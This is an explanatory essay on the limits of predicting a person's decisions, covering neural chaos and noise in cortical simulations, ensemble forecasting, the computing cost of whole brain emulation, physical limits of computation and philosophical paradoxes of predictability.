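In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated, from recordings inside individual neurons in the cortex of living rats, that one extra spike in one cell sets off about 28 more among the cells it connects to. Each of those can trigger others, so the disturbance spreads quickly. They took this as evidence that the cortex relies mainly on how often neurons fire, since it could hardly rely on exact spike times if one stray spike disrupts so many others.

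Researchers cannot return a living brain to an earlier state and rerun it with one spike changed, but they can do this in a simulation. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the simulation's complete state and restarted it twice from that point, changing only the random numbers that determined events such as synapse failures. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the two runs' neuron voltages was more than half what it would have been between unrelated runs. The runs remained slightly similar for up to 400 milliseconds. Adding six neighbouring circuits, for a total of about 220,000 neurons, made little difference to how quickly the runs diverged.

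To separate the effects of noise and chaos, they then used the same randomness in both runs and added a single spike to one neuron in one of them. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a pulse of current so weak that it shifted most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge. The circuit is therefore chaotic even without noise.

In the opposite test, they left the noise on but gave each neuron a recording of the spikes from an earlier run, so a change in one cell could not affect the others. The voltages still varied from run to run, but less than before, and an extra spike caused only a small, brief disturbance.

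Nolte and colleagues also switched off different kinds of noise in turn. Synaptic failures alone made the runs diverge about as fast as all the noise together. Ion channels that open at random, acting alone, made them diverge much more slowly, though the model included these channels in only 1,137 neurons. The researchers estimated that a source of noise missing from the model would speed up the divergence only if it shifted a neuron's voltage by about a millivolt.

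The two restarted runs show roughly the best a superintelligence could do. Comparing them is like testing a forecast that starts from the exact state of every neuron and synapse, uses exactly the right rules, and goes wrong only because random events are unpredictable. In a real brain, those events depend on molecular motions that quantum uncertainty makes unpredictable almost at once. If the model is accurate, nobody could forecast the exact spikes in a piece of cortex that receives no outside input more than a few tenths of a second ahead. But the model is based on two-week-old rats and covers a tiny piece of tissue cut off from the rest of the brain.

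### Chaos at larger scales

AI Impacts surveyed the evidence for chaos at scales from single molecules to whole societies. One of the clearest cases is the guinea pig's inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that helps coordinate movement. Its neurons behave like coupled pendulums, which can move chaotically even though a single pendulum swings regularly. Their Lyapunov time is about 5 to 10 milliseconds.

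At the scale of the whole brain, the best evidence comes from EEG recordings during epileptic seizures, which are clearly chaotic. Their Lyapunov time, a measure of how quickly small prediction errors grow, is 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. These are errors in a much coarser quantity than the voltage of one cell, because each electrode records the combined activity of millions of neurons.

| System | Time for an error to double | Gain from measuring 1,000 times more precisely |
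|---|---|---|
| Pinball between three disks | 0.43 bounces | 4.3 bounces |
| Guinea pig inferior olive | 5 to 10 milliseconds | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds |
| Human EEG during a seizure | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds |

Researchers disagree about whether a normal EEG is chaotic. Some have found signs of chaos in it, while others have shown that certain kinds of noise would look much the same. If it is chaotic, the chaos involves many variables, which makes it hard to identify from a recording. AI Impacts says that noise and chaos would both be serious obstacles to prediction. Better measurements would extend a superintelligence's forecasts of chaotic activity a little, but they would not help it predict noise that has not happened yet.

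From this evidence, AI Impacts concludes that the brain's dynamics can become unpredictable in less than a second, even for an observer with the best possible knowledge of its state. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts makes the stronger claim that wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original's behaviour within a second.

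This reasoning has two problems. First, it treats the Lyapunov time as the prediction horizon. If the initial error is a millionth of what the observer can tolerate, it has to double 20 times before the forecast fails, which takes 6 to 10 seconds at the rate measured during seizures. Second, the evidence is about voltages and spikes, and two brains with different spikes could still produce the same behaviour. "Less than a second" is a fair estimate for exact spike times in the cortex, but the survey doesn't establish it for what a person thinks or does.

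### Reliable responses in a chaotic brain

People can catch a ball, so chaos can't completely control the brain's activity. In a further experiment, Nolte and colleagues gave their simulated circuit input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. They used spikes recorded from rats whose whiskers were being moved. The two runs still diverged as quickly as before, but they no longer drifted so far apart. Some neurons now fired at the same times in every run, to within a few milliseconds.

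The input was weak, making up at most 7 per cent of the connections to the neurons in any of the layers studied. Removing the circuit's own response to the input made most of the neurons less reliable. So the connections that amplify noise when the circuit has no input also help to spread a reliable response when it receives input.

Theoretical work has found something similar. In *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks*, Lajoie, Thivierge and Shea-Brown (2014) calculated how unpredictable the spikes are in a chaotic network that receives a known, changing input. A single neuron in the network produced about 9 bits of unpredictability a second, compared with about 29 for a neuron firing at random at the same average rate. The whole network's unpredictability was at least ten times smaller than the single-neuron figure would suggest, because the neurons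 constrain one another's firing.

In *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016) gave strongly chaotic networks one of two very similar inputs and trained a decoder to identify which from the spikes. The decoder did this easily without knowing the network's starting state, and it needed only a small group of neurons.

Animal experiments also provide some direct evidence. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) describes recordings from neurons in mice that were feeling for objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. AI Impacts describes experiments on rabbits in which activity in the part of the brain that processes smells was normally chaotic. When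 a rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognise, the activity became regular, with a different pattern for each smell.

The brain may also have ways to suppress chaos without any input. In *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026) studied a model with three equations, which represent neurons that excite others, neurons that inhibit others and a general background drive. The model was chaotic in about 87 per cent of the settings they tried. They then let the excitatory neurons drive the inhibitory ones, as happens in real cortex, and added a mechanism that pulls the background drive back towards a normal level. The chaos turned into a regular rhythm, and the activity varied 93 per cent less.

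This shows that simple feedback *can* suppress chaos, but it's weak evidence that cortex works this way. The equations come from ecology, and Borjkhani and colleagues don't claim that the terms correspond to real synapses. They also cite a different model in which the same kind of regulation creates chaos. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) explains the variability of sensory cortex without chaos, attributing it to stable dynamics that keep pulling activity back towards a single state, which depends on the stimulus.

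An observer can use this reliability only if it knows what will reach the person's senses. If the superintelligence knew exactly what the woman would see and hear for the next minute, it could probably predict many of the spikes in her sensory cortex. Prediction would be much harder while she lay in bed with her eyes closed, thinking about the jobs.

### Do small errors reach a decision?

For molecular noise to make the woman's choice unpredictable, it has to affect a synapse, then a spike, then the activity of a whole circuit and finally her decision. The evidence is good for the steps up to a small circuit but much weaker for the last step.

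AI Impacts says that a non-chaotic scale somewhere in the middle would break this chain. Computers have such a scale because their circuits constantly push every voltage back towards the value for 0 or 1, so the random motion of electrons almost never changes a calculation. According to AI Impacts, the brain has no scale that is always free of chaos, because researchers have found both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every level.

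But the examples come from a sea slug's neuron, a guinea pig's brainstem, a rabbit's sense of smell and a human seizure. Chaotic systems at different scales form a chain only if each one passes its errors on to the next, in the same brain at the same time. AI Impacts accepts that this is hard to show, but thinks it probably happens in at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances.

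A brain could stop errors from spreading by using many neurons for the same job. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network with far more neurons than it needs to represent a stimulus. Its individual spikes vary a great deal, but its representation stays stable because many different patterns of spikes can represent the same stimulus.

As a rough calculation, suppose that spikes from 10,000 neurons in the woman's brain push her towards the job abroad, spikes from another 10,000 push her towards the job at home, and she chooses the job with more spikes. If each neuron fires about five times in the second before she decides, each group produces about 50,000 spikes. If the neurons' spike counts vary randomly and independently, the difference between the two totals will typically fluctuate by about √100,000, or 316 spikes.

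If the neurons for the job abroad fire 5 per cent more often on average, their lead is 2,500 spikes, nearly eight times the typical fluctuation, so noise will practically never change the result. If their lead is only 100 spikes, the person will choose that job about 62 per cent of the time, and one synaptic failure could occasionally change the outcome. Real decisions are more complicated, and noise that many neurons share averages out much less well. But in almost any scheme of this kind, noise makes much difference only when the options are nearly tied.

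Some evidence suggests that very small events in the brain can affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents could detect when researchers stimulated a single neuron in their cortex. However, the researchers made that neuron fire a rapid burst of spikes, a much larger disturbance than one synapse failing.

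So molecular errors probably affect some decisions, though far from all of them. On Tuesday evening, a few stray spikes might determine whether the woman picks up her phone now or in ten minutes. If she picks it up now, she may catch her father before he goes to bed and have a conversation that otherwise wouldn't have happened. A person makes many trivial, nearly tied choices like this every day, so two copies of her that began Monday in the same state would almost certainly be having different conversations by Friday. Both copies could still take the job abroad if she had strong enough reasons to go.

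### Forecasting the odds

Weather forecasters have the same problem. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place and season give better predictions. The atmosphere's statistics are still much more predictable than its exact state, so forecasters can be confident that July in Paris will be warmer than January.

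Forecasters also give odds for particular days. They run a simulation dozens of times from slightly different starting states, and if it rains in 70 per cent of the runs, they give a 70 per cent chance of rain. Such forecasts are *calibrated* if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given that figure. A superintelligence could treat the woman the same way. If it simulated her week a thousand times, with different random events in each run, and she took the job abroad in 800 of them, it would give that choice an 80 per cent chance. It would not learn from any of those runs the exact wording of her email or the minute when she will send it.

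AI Impacts doubts that even this would always work, because the statistics of a chaotic system may themselves change chaotically. The woman might spend the week excited after one phone call or guilty after another, and her thoughts would be quite different in each case. But a good set of simulations would include both possibilities in the right proportions. The odds would be less informative, perhaps 55 per cent instead of 80, but still accurate. Calibrated odds would be impossible only if something like Aaronson's freebits affected her choice, or if the superintelligence's model of her brain was inaccurate.

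The second possibility is a real danger, as weather forecasting shows. Selz and Craig found that AI weather models trained on past data fail to capture how tiny errors grow, according to Eos. A model trained on the woman's past behaviour might have the same fault. Its simulations would then all come out nearly alike, and its stated confidence in any prediction would be far too high.

AI Impacts also suggests that beyond about a second, rules of thumb about people might predict someone better than a detailed model of their brain, just as climate records predict the weather better than simulations do beyond ten days. This seems too pessimistic. Beyond ten days, a single simulated day is no better a forecast than a random day from the same season, so it does worse than the seasonal average. But an average over many good simulations at worst converges to the same answer as the historical records.

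It can also do better than the records if something in the system changes slowly, as some variables in the brain do. For example, forecasters can say months ahead that a winter is likely to be unusually wet in some places because they have measured the temperature of the Pacific, which changes much more slowly than the air's.

### Why habits and beliefs outlast spikes

On Monday, a superintelligence could predict with near certainty that the woman will know her father's name on Friday, although it couldn't predict a single spike that will be involved when she says it. Long-term memories can't depend on the exact pattern of spikes from one moment to the next, because they survive when surgeons cool a brain until it is electrically silent. That cooling disturbs the brain's spikes far more than chaos could. If synapse strengths store these memories, each memory probably involves enough synapses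 that random changes in a few don't matter.

Habits are predictable for a similar reason. If the woman has drunk coffee every morning for ten years, many slightly different brain states on Friday morning will all lead her to the kettle. If something distracts her, she will probably make the coffee a few minutes later. Her habit corrects small errors, as the sides of the bowl do for the marble. But the exact movements of her hand will vary, and she might break the habit if she's ill or has run out of coffee.

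Her choice between the jobs could be either kind. If she firmly believes she must look after her father, that belief will affect every conversation she has that week, and a superintelligence that knew about it on Monday could be confident that she will stay. If she is evenly torn, her decision may depend on her mood when she wakes up on Friday, and no amount of intelligence could make the prediction certain.

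Chaos is a much smaller obstacle to reading a person's present thoughts than to predicting future ones, because errors need time to grow. An observer who records the brain continuously can replace each measurement before it goes out of date, as weather stations do. The observer also doesn't need the exact time of every spike if a thought depends on the overall activity of thousands of neurons.

Chaos matters a little more if the superintelligence reads her thoughts by running a copy of her brain and asking the copy what she is thinking. The copy's spikes would stop matching hers within a few tenths of a second, before it had heard the whole question. If she was thinking steadily about the job abroad, most copies would still report that. But if she was about to stop thinking about it, some copies would report it and others would already be thinking about something else.

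## What it would cost to simulate a brain

Suppose an observer has measured the woman's brain in enough detail. Premise 4 also requires a computer that can work out what the brain will do next, and the usual way is to simulate it in small steps. The computer stores the brain's state as a list of numbers, x, and applies a rule, f, that gives the state a moment later:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)).

Here I is the input reaching the brain from outside at that moment. The computer then applies the rule to the new state, and repeats. In a very simple model, x could be the voltage of every neuron. The rule might make each voltage leak away gradually, jump when a spike arrives and reset when the neuron fires.

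*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a whole brain emulation as an attempt to match the brain's parts and how they affect one another, at a chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a programmer could build an emulation without understanding how a brain thinks. The programmer would need a full list of the parts and a rule for how each part responds to its neighbours, though deciding which parts matter takes some understanding of the brain.

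The amount of computing depends on three things:

operations per second = items × operations per item per step × steps per second.

A more detailed simulation has to track more items, and it needs more time steps because smaller things change faster. A model of spiking neurons can use steps of a millisecond, but a model of individual molecules needs steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds because the atoms in a molecule vibrate almost that fast. The molecular model therefore takes a trillion times as many steps to cover the same length of time.

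### The cost at each level of detail

The table gives the roadmap's estimates for running a human brain in real time. An operation is one addition or multiplication. The last two columns show how long each of two computers would need to simulate one second of brain activity. The first is El Capitan, a supercomputer in California that performed 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in a standard test in 2025. The second is an AI data centre with several hundred thousand chips, like the largest of 2026, which can do roughly 10²¹ operations a second at lower precision.

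| What the model tracks | Items | Steps per second | Operations per second | El Capitan | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 0.6 milliseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁹ | 6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Voltages and currents along each neuron | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 1.5 hours | 10 seconds |
| Small molecules, by concentration | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2 months | 3 hours |
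| Proteins, by concentration | 10¹⁹ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 21 months | 28 hours |
| Where the protein complexes are | 10²¹ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 18,000 years | 32 years |
| Every molecule | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 13 million times the age of the universe | 23,000 times the age of the universe |

In the first two rows, the items are connections, each needing one operation per step in the first row and ten in the second. The third row divides each neuron into about 10,000 short pieces and allows 1,000 operations to update each piece. The fourth row uses ten times as many pieces and tracks a hundred substances in each, and the fifth tracks a thousand. The roadmap's figure of 1,000 operations per item, which it uses from the third row down, is a guess.

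In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) noticed that the roadmap gives 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons, although its method seems to give 10¹⁹. The table uses the higher figure. The times assume that the machines run at full speed, but real simulations spend much of their time moving data between chips.

Most participants in the roadmap's workshop expected the sufficient level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and small molecules. The AI data centre is a hundred times faster than it needs to be to simulate spiking neurons, but ten thousand times too slow to simulate small molecules.

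The roadmap was too optimistic about prices. On its faster forecast, a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019. Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed in the standard test, did so in 2022 and cost about 600 million dollars.

### A lower estimate for a different task

Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts, asked how much computing would be enough to do any cognitive task as well as a human brain. His estimates are mostly lower than the roadmap's, partly because he counts only the spikes that arrive at synapses, whereas the roadmap updates every connection at every step. He starts with

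10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second.

The firing rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites an estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He then allows between 1 and 100 operations each time a spike arrives at a synapse. One operation is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the rest allow for complications such as how a spike's effect rises and fades. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

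The computer also has to decide when each neuron fires, and the cost of that depends heavily on the model of the neuron:

| Model of a neuron | Operations per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| A unit in an artificial neural network | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for ion channels | 10¹⁷ |
| A deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 10²¹ |
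| The detailed neuron itself | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

The fourth row comes from work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The prediction took a network with seven layers and about ten million operations for each millisecond. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with one small layer was enough. Carlsmith takes the result as a sign that neurons may be more complicated than simple models assume, but he doesn't think one result is strong evidence. Beniaguev's team also thought a smaller network might work.

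A neuron's shape gives some reason to expect a lower figure. Its dendrites form a branching tree, so each branch can process only the inputs that reach it. In a toy example, Carlsmith compares a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and decides whether to fire with one whose ten branches each process 100 inputs first. The first takes 1,010 operations and the second 1,120. The lower figure is much less certain if the computer has to update every branch at every step, even when no spikes arrive.

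Learning may not add much computation. Some of the learning rules he considered would only about double the amount needed. One kind would need far more, but he had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses it. He concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. One reason for the second estimate is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's principle it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because computing without erasing bits is possible in principle.

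Published estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ floating-point operations per second, according to AI Impacts. Carlsmith's range is the best-argued of those discussed here, but it may be too low for predicting a particular person. A program could do the woman's job as well as she does without sharing her memories or her feelings about her father, so it might well accept a different offer from the one she would.

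### The price of a forecast

To estimate the odds for Friday, simulating the woman's brain a thousand times from Monday would cover about 3.5 × 10⁸ seconds of brain activity. Running at full efficiency, the AI data centre would take six minutes if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to simulate a brain. Using the roadmap's estimate for spiking neurons, it would take 40 days, and the forecast would arrive five weeks after Friday. If the simulation included voltages and currents along each neuron, it would take 110 years.

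The simulated brain also needs surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating sights, sounds and touch convincingly enough for a person would take several hundred trillion operations a second, far less than most estimates for the brain itself. But forecasting her thoughts also requires predicting what will happen around her. If her father is likely to ring on Thursday, the computer has to work out what he will say, and simulating his brain would take as much computation as simulating hers.

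### The most that a kilogram can compute

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann used quantum theory to estimate the greatest rate at which any piece of matter could process information. He combined Einstein's formula for the energy of a mass, E = mc², with Planck's constant, h, which relates energy to frequency:

mc²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram.

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more exact limit in 1998. A computer has to change from one physical state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. They showed that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds for each such change. The maximum rate is therefore

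4E/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second for a kilogram.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer at this limit could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. All of its mass would have to be available as energy, and its temperature would be several hundred million degrees. Nobody knows how to build or control such a machine.

A cooler computer is easier to imagine. If it were made of silicon and could use one electronvolt per atom, a typical energy for chemical reactions, the same formula would allow about 2 × 10⁴⁰ changes a second per kilogram.

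Even this limit doesn't rule out simulating every molecule in real time, the bottom row of the table. One addition or multiplication takes perhaps 10,000 elementary changes, so the simulation needs about 10⁴⁷ changes a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do more than that, while the silicon machine would have to weigh at least 5,000 tonnes. If it erased a bit with every change, it would use nearly 1 per cent of the Sun's output even at 3 degrees above absolute zero. No known law rules the simulation out, but a superintelligence would need either engineering on an astronomical scale or a way to compute with very little erasure.

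### Simulating the full quantum state

The physical limits are much tighter for an exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer. Each added two-state particle doubles the length of the description, so fifty of them already take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, numbers. Those would fill 18 petabytes, more than El Capitan's main memory. Lloyd's kilogram, with its 2 × 10³¹ bits, could store the general state of only 97 such particles, while a brain has about 10²⁶ atoms.

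No known method lets ordinary computers avoid this exponential growth in computation in every case, but nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Chemists often avoid it with approximations that work well when the particles are not too strongly linked. Quantum states in the brain lose their coherence so quickly that such approximations would probably be enough for anything that affects thought.

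A quantum computer would avoid the exponential growth in computing resources because its parts can share a joint state. Richard Feynman proposed this kind of simulation in the early 1980s, and in 1996 Lloyd showed how to do it efficiently when each particle interacts with only a few others at a time. The computer divides time into short steps and applies the small interactions one after another within each step. Doubling the number of particles roughly doubles the number of qubits needed.

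A quantum computer would still need something like 10²⁶ reliable qubits to simulate a brain, and existing machines have at most a few thousand unreliable ones. It would also need a starting state, and the no-cloning theorem rules out copying the state of the woman's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that at this level the main obstacle may be scanning rather than computing. Even with the right starting state, each run would end in only one measured outcome, so the superintelligence would have to repeat the simulation many times to estimate how likely each outcome is.

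### Processes with no shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet orbiting a lone star will be in a million years by putting the date into a formula. For some other processes, the quickest way to find the result may be to go through every step. Stephen Wolfram named this property *computational irreducibility* in the 1980s.

He studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In the version called Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Rule 90 has a shortcut for finding a cell's colour after 1,024 steps. One needs to check only the starting colours of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right. If exactly one was black, the cell will be black.

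Rule 30 is about as simple but produces patterns that look random. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it or proved that none exists. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the colour of the central cell after n steps always takes at least about n steps of work.

The proved results concern other systems. Matthew Cook showed that Rule 110 can run any computer program, given the right starting row. A 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns implies that no single method can predict the result of every program in far fewer steps than the program takes, so there is no general shortcut for Rule 110. But this applies to the hardest cases, and many programs it can run are easy to predict.

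The claim that brains are irreducible is a conjecture, though it is plausible for some thinking. If the woman works out a budget for life abroad in her head, a predictor probably has to do the sums too. But her sister can predict that a cruel remark will upset her without simulating her neurons. A process can also be irreducible in detail but predictable in outline. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some apparently irreducible cellular automata could be described coarsely by simpler rules, and some of those rules had results that could be predicted without running every step.

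Irreducibility also puts no limit on how fast the steps happen, and a transistor can switch a million times during a single spike. But communication between chips does limit the simulation's speed. If the chips fill a building 300 metres long and exchange spikes after each simulated millisecond, a signal at the speed of light needs a microsecond to cross the building. The simulation could then run at most about a thousand times faster than the brain, covering four days in about six minutes.

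### Can a simple model replace a chaotic neuron?

The simulations in the table that need less computation are enough only if neurons can be coarse-grained, meaning modeled accurately without tracking every molecule. Physicists can do this for a laser, predicting how the light grows and fades without tracking each atom. Heninger and Johnson argue that there may be no adequate simple model of chaotic neurons. Small molecular differences die away in a neuron without chaos, so a few variables determine what it does, but in a chaotic neuron they grow until they change when it fires. A model that leaves out the molecules will then get the spikes wrong, and adding more detail only delays the error.

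This argument works well against predicting exact spikes, which the prediction horizon rules out anyway, but less well against simulating how a person thinks. A model can replace the missing molecular events with random numbers that have the right statistics. If a synapse fails to release its chemical on 60 per cent of spikes, the computer can draw a random number for each spike to make the simulated synapse fail at the same rate. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest this kind of "softer" emulation, whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The result would be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

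If the simulation used the woman's own wiring and included random synaptic failures, each run would produce one possible week for her, and many runs together would give the odds of different weeks.

The amount of computation needed depends largely on whether the right statistics are simple. Carlsmith reports that the computer scientist Paul Christiano expected random draws for synapses to take little computation, while the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in complicated ways. For example, a synapse's failures may depend on its recent history, in which case a fixed probability of 60 per cent would be wrong. Simple statistics can be hard to find. Engineers have tried for over a century to find simple equations for the average flow of a turbulent fluid, and they still rely on approximations that they adjust for each type of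 problem.

Research on one circuit suggests that a model can get many details wrong and still behave correctly. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce a rhythm that moves the stomach muscles. Researchers simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce its smooth changes from one mode of activity to another. A simplified brain model might behave correctly on an ordinary day but go wrong when the person is ill or frightened.

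As a direct test, Sandberg and Bostrom propose building the most detailed model possible of a small piece of brain, then simplifying it gradually until its behaviour changes noticeably.

### What researchers have simulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020 Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. In 2024 a team in Beijing connected a detailed model of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food in a zigzag like a real worm. This is only one of the worm's many behaviours, and the team had adjusted the model's connections to fit recordings of real worms' neurons.

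Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, whose brain has about 400 times as many neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated most of an adult fly's brain using its wiring map and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. They used the same simple rule for when each neuron fires. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Roughly nine in ten of the predictions they checked matched experiments. The model runs on a laptop, but its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and it doesn't learn or have states such as hunger.

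In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. A small number of the model's output neurons determined which action the body took, but ready-made programs moved the legs, so the realistic walking is not evidence that the brain model is accurate.

For larger brains, the simulations say more about computers than about behaviour:

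| Simulation | Neurons | Time for one simulated second | Match to a real brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 50 days | Some realistic rhythms |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 26 minutes | None tested in detail |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 1 to 2 minutes | Resting brain scans |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | About half a minute | No behaviour tested |

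Izhikevich's computers could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the whole network at every step. The Fudan model used over 14,000 graphics chips and closely matched a person's resting fMRI scans. But the researchers had tuned it to those scans, which average over huge numbers of neurons. Nobody knows how the person's individual neurons were connected.

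The mouse simulation is much more detailed. A team from Japan and the Allen Institute divided each neuron into several pieces and simulated the currents in them, using nearly all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The simulation ran about 30 times slower than real time, and a human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons as the model. Simulating a human brain in real time would therefore take roughly 300,000 Fugakus, or about 10²³ operations a second. The roadmap's estimate for this level of detail is 10²², even though it is based on far more pieces per neuron than the mouse model has. So the computation needed may be well over ten times the roadmap's estimate, at least with present software.

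IBM's simulated network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but it couldn't hold a conversation or recognise a face. Anyone with enough computer memory can create billions of simulated neurons and connect them by general rules. One person's brain differs from another's in which neurons connect, how strongly, and how each one responds. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation of an individual has to resemble that individual's brain more than any other, and keep most of its memories and skills. They suggest that someone who knew a pet should be able to recognise its emulation. No existing simulation has passed such a test for any animal.

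Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of experimental data is the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They think that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, is a reason for caution. According to a guide on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, the project produced useful tools and data, but several of its goals were harder to reach than expected. The Allen Institute expects a human brain emulation to take a few more decades.

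## Limits on a predictor that is part of the world it predicts

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) considers a box with a red light, a green light and a slot for messages. The box flashes green if someone puts in the word "red", and red if they put in "green". If a perfect forecaster, like the intellect Laplace imagined, had to put its forecast of the next flash into the slot, the forecast would be wrong whichever colour it named.

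The box needs only a few wires and a switch, and it would work even in a deterministic universe that a superintelligence had measured exactly. The limit therefore doesn't depend on noise, chaos or the amount of computation required. A person can do what the box does. If the superintelligence tells the woman that she will take the job abroad, and she cares more about proving it wrong than about which job she gets, she will take the job at home.

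Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. Determinism seems to guarantee that a correct forecast exists, but the box will make any forecast it receives wrong.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper wrote about limits of this kind in 1950. He later claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof is in *The Open Universe*. Informally, if a scientist in 1957 could predict the exact content of a later discovery, the discovery would already belong to the knowledge of 1957. This limits what a superintelligence can know about its own future ideas, but not about a slower thinker's. If it forecasts on Monday a clever compromise that the woman will think of on Thursday, it has the idea three days before she does, which is consistent with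 Popper's argument.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, was more interested in what the person herself should believe. If a scientist shows the woman a complete description of her brain, including the decision she is about to make, and she believes it, her brain changes and the description is out of date. The scientist could write a description that allows for the effect of her believing it, but it would be accurate only if she did believe it. MacKay concluded that until she decides, she could reject any forecast of her decision without being wrong, even though a forecast the scientist kept private could still be correct.

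In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) argued that a forecast of someone's choice might fail even if the forecaster keeps it secret. He imagined a person who wants to falsify the forecast, has all the forecaster's information and can work out what it implies before she chooses. If the information implied that she would go abroad, she would work this out and stay. Scriven concluded that the information can't imply a correct forecast.

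But in a deterministic universe, complete information implies what she will do. The argument shows only that she and the forecaster can't both finish their calculations in time. To predict her, the forecaster has to predict the result of her calculation, which is about the forecaster's own calculation, and so on without end. Ismael notes that Scriven's version led to a debate about which of the two calculates faster. A superintelligence would calculate faster than the woman, and she also lacks its data about her brain.

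Scriven also describes a much easier defence, choosing at random. In the real world, she could let a quantum random number generator pick the job, and no forecaster could then expect to be right more than half the time. But she would have to accept whichever job it picked.

### Determinism survives

The box in the paradox is itself deterministic, because the word that goes into the slot settles which light comes on. Izolda Takács therefore goes too far in arguing that the paradox makes scientific determinism self-contradictory. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also rejects the idea that the paradox makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable. Even if it did, that would do little to reassure people who find determinism disturbing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, they are alarmed that the distant past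 settles what they do, whether or not any demon could predict it.

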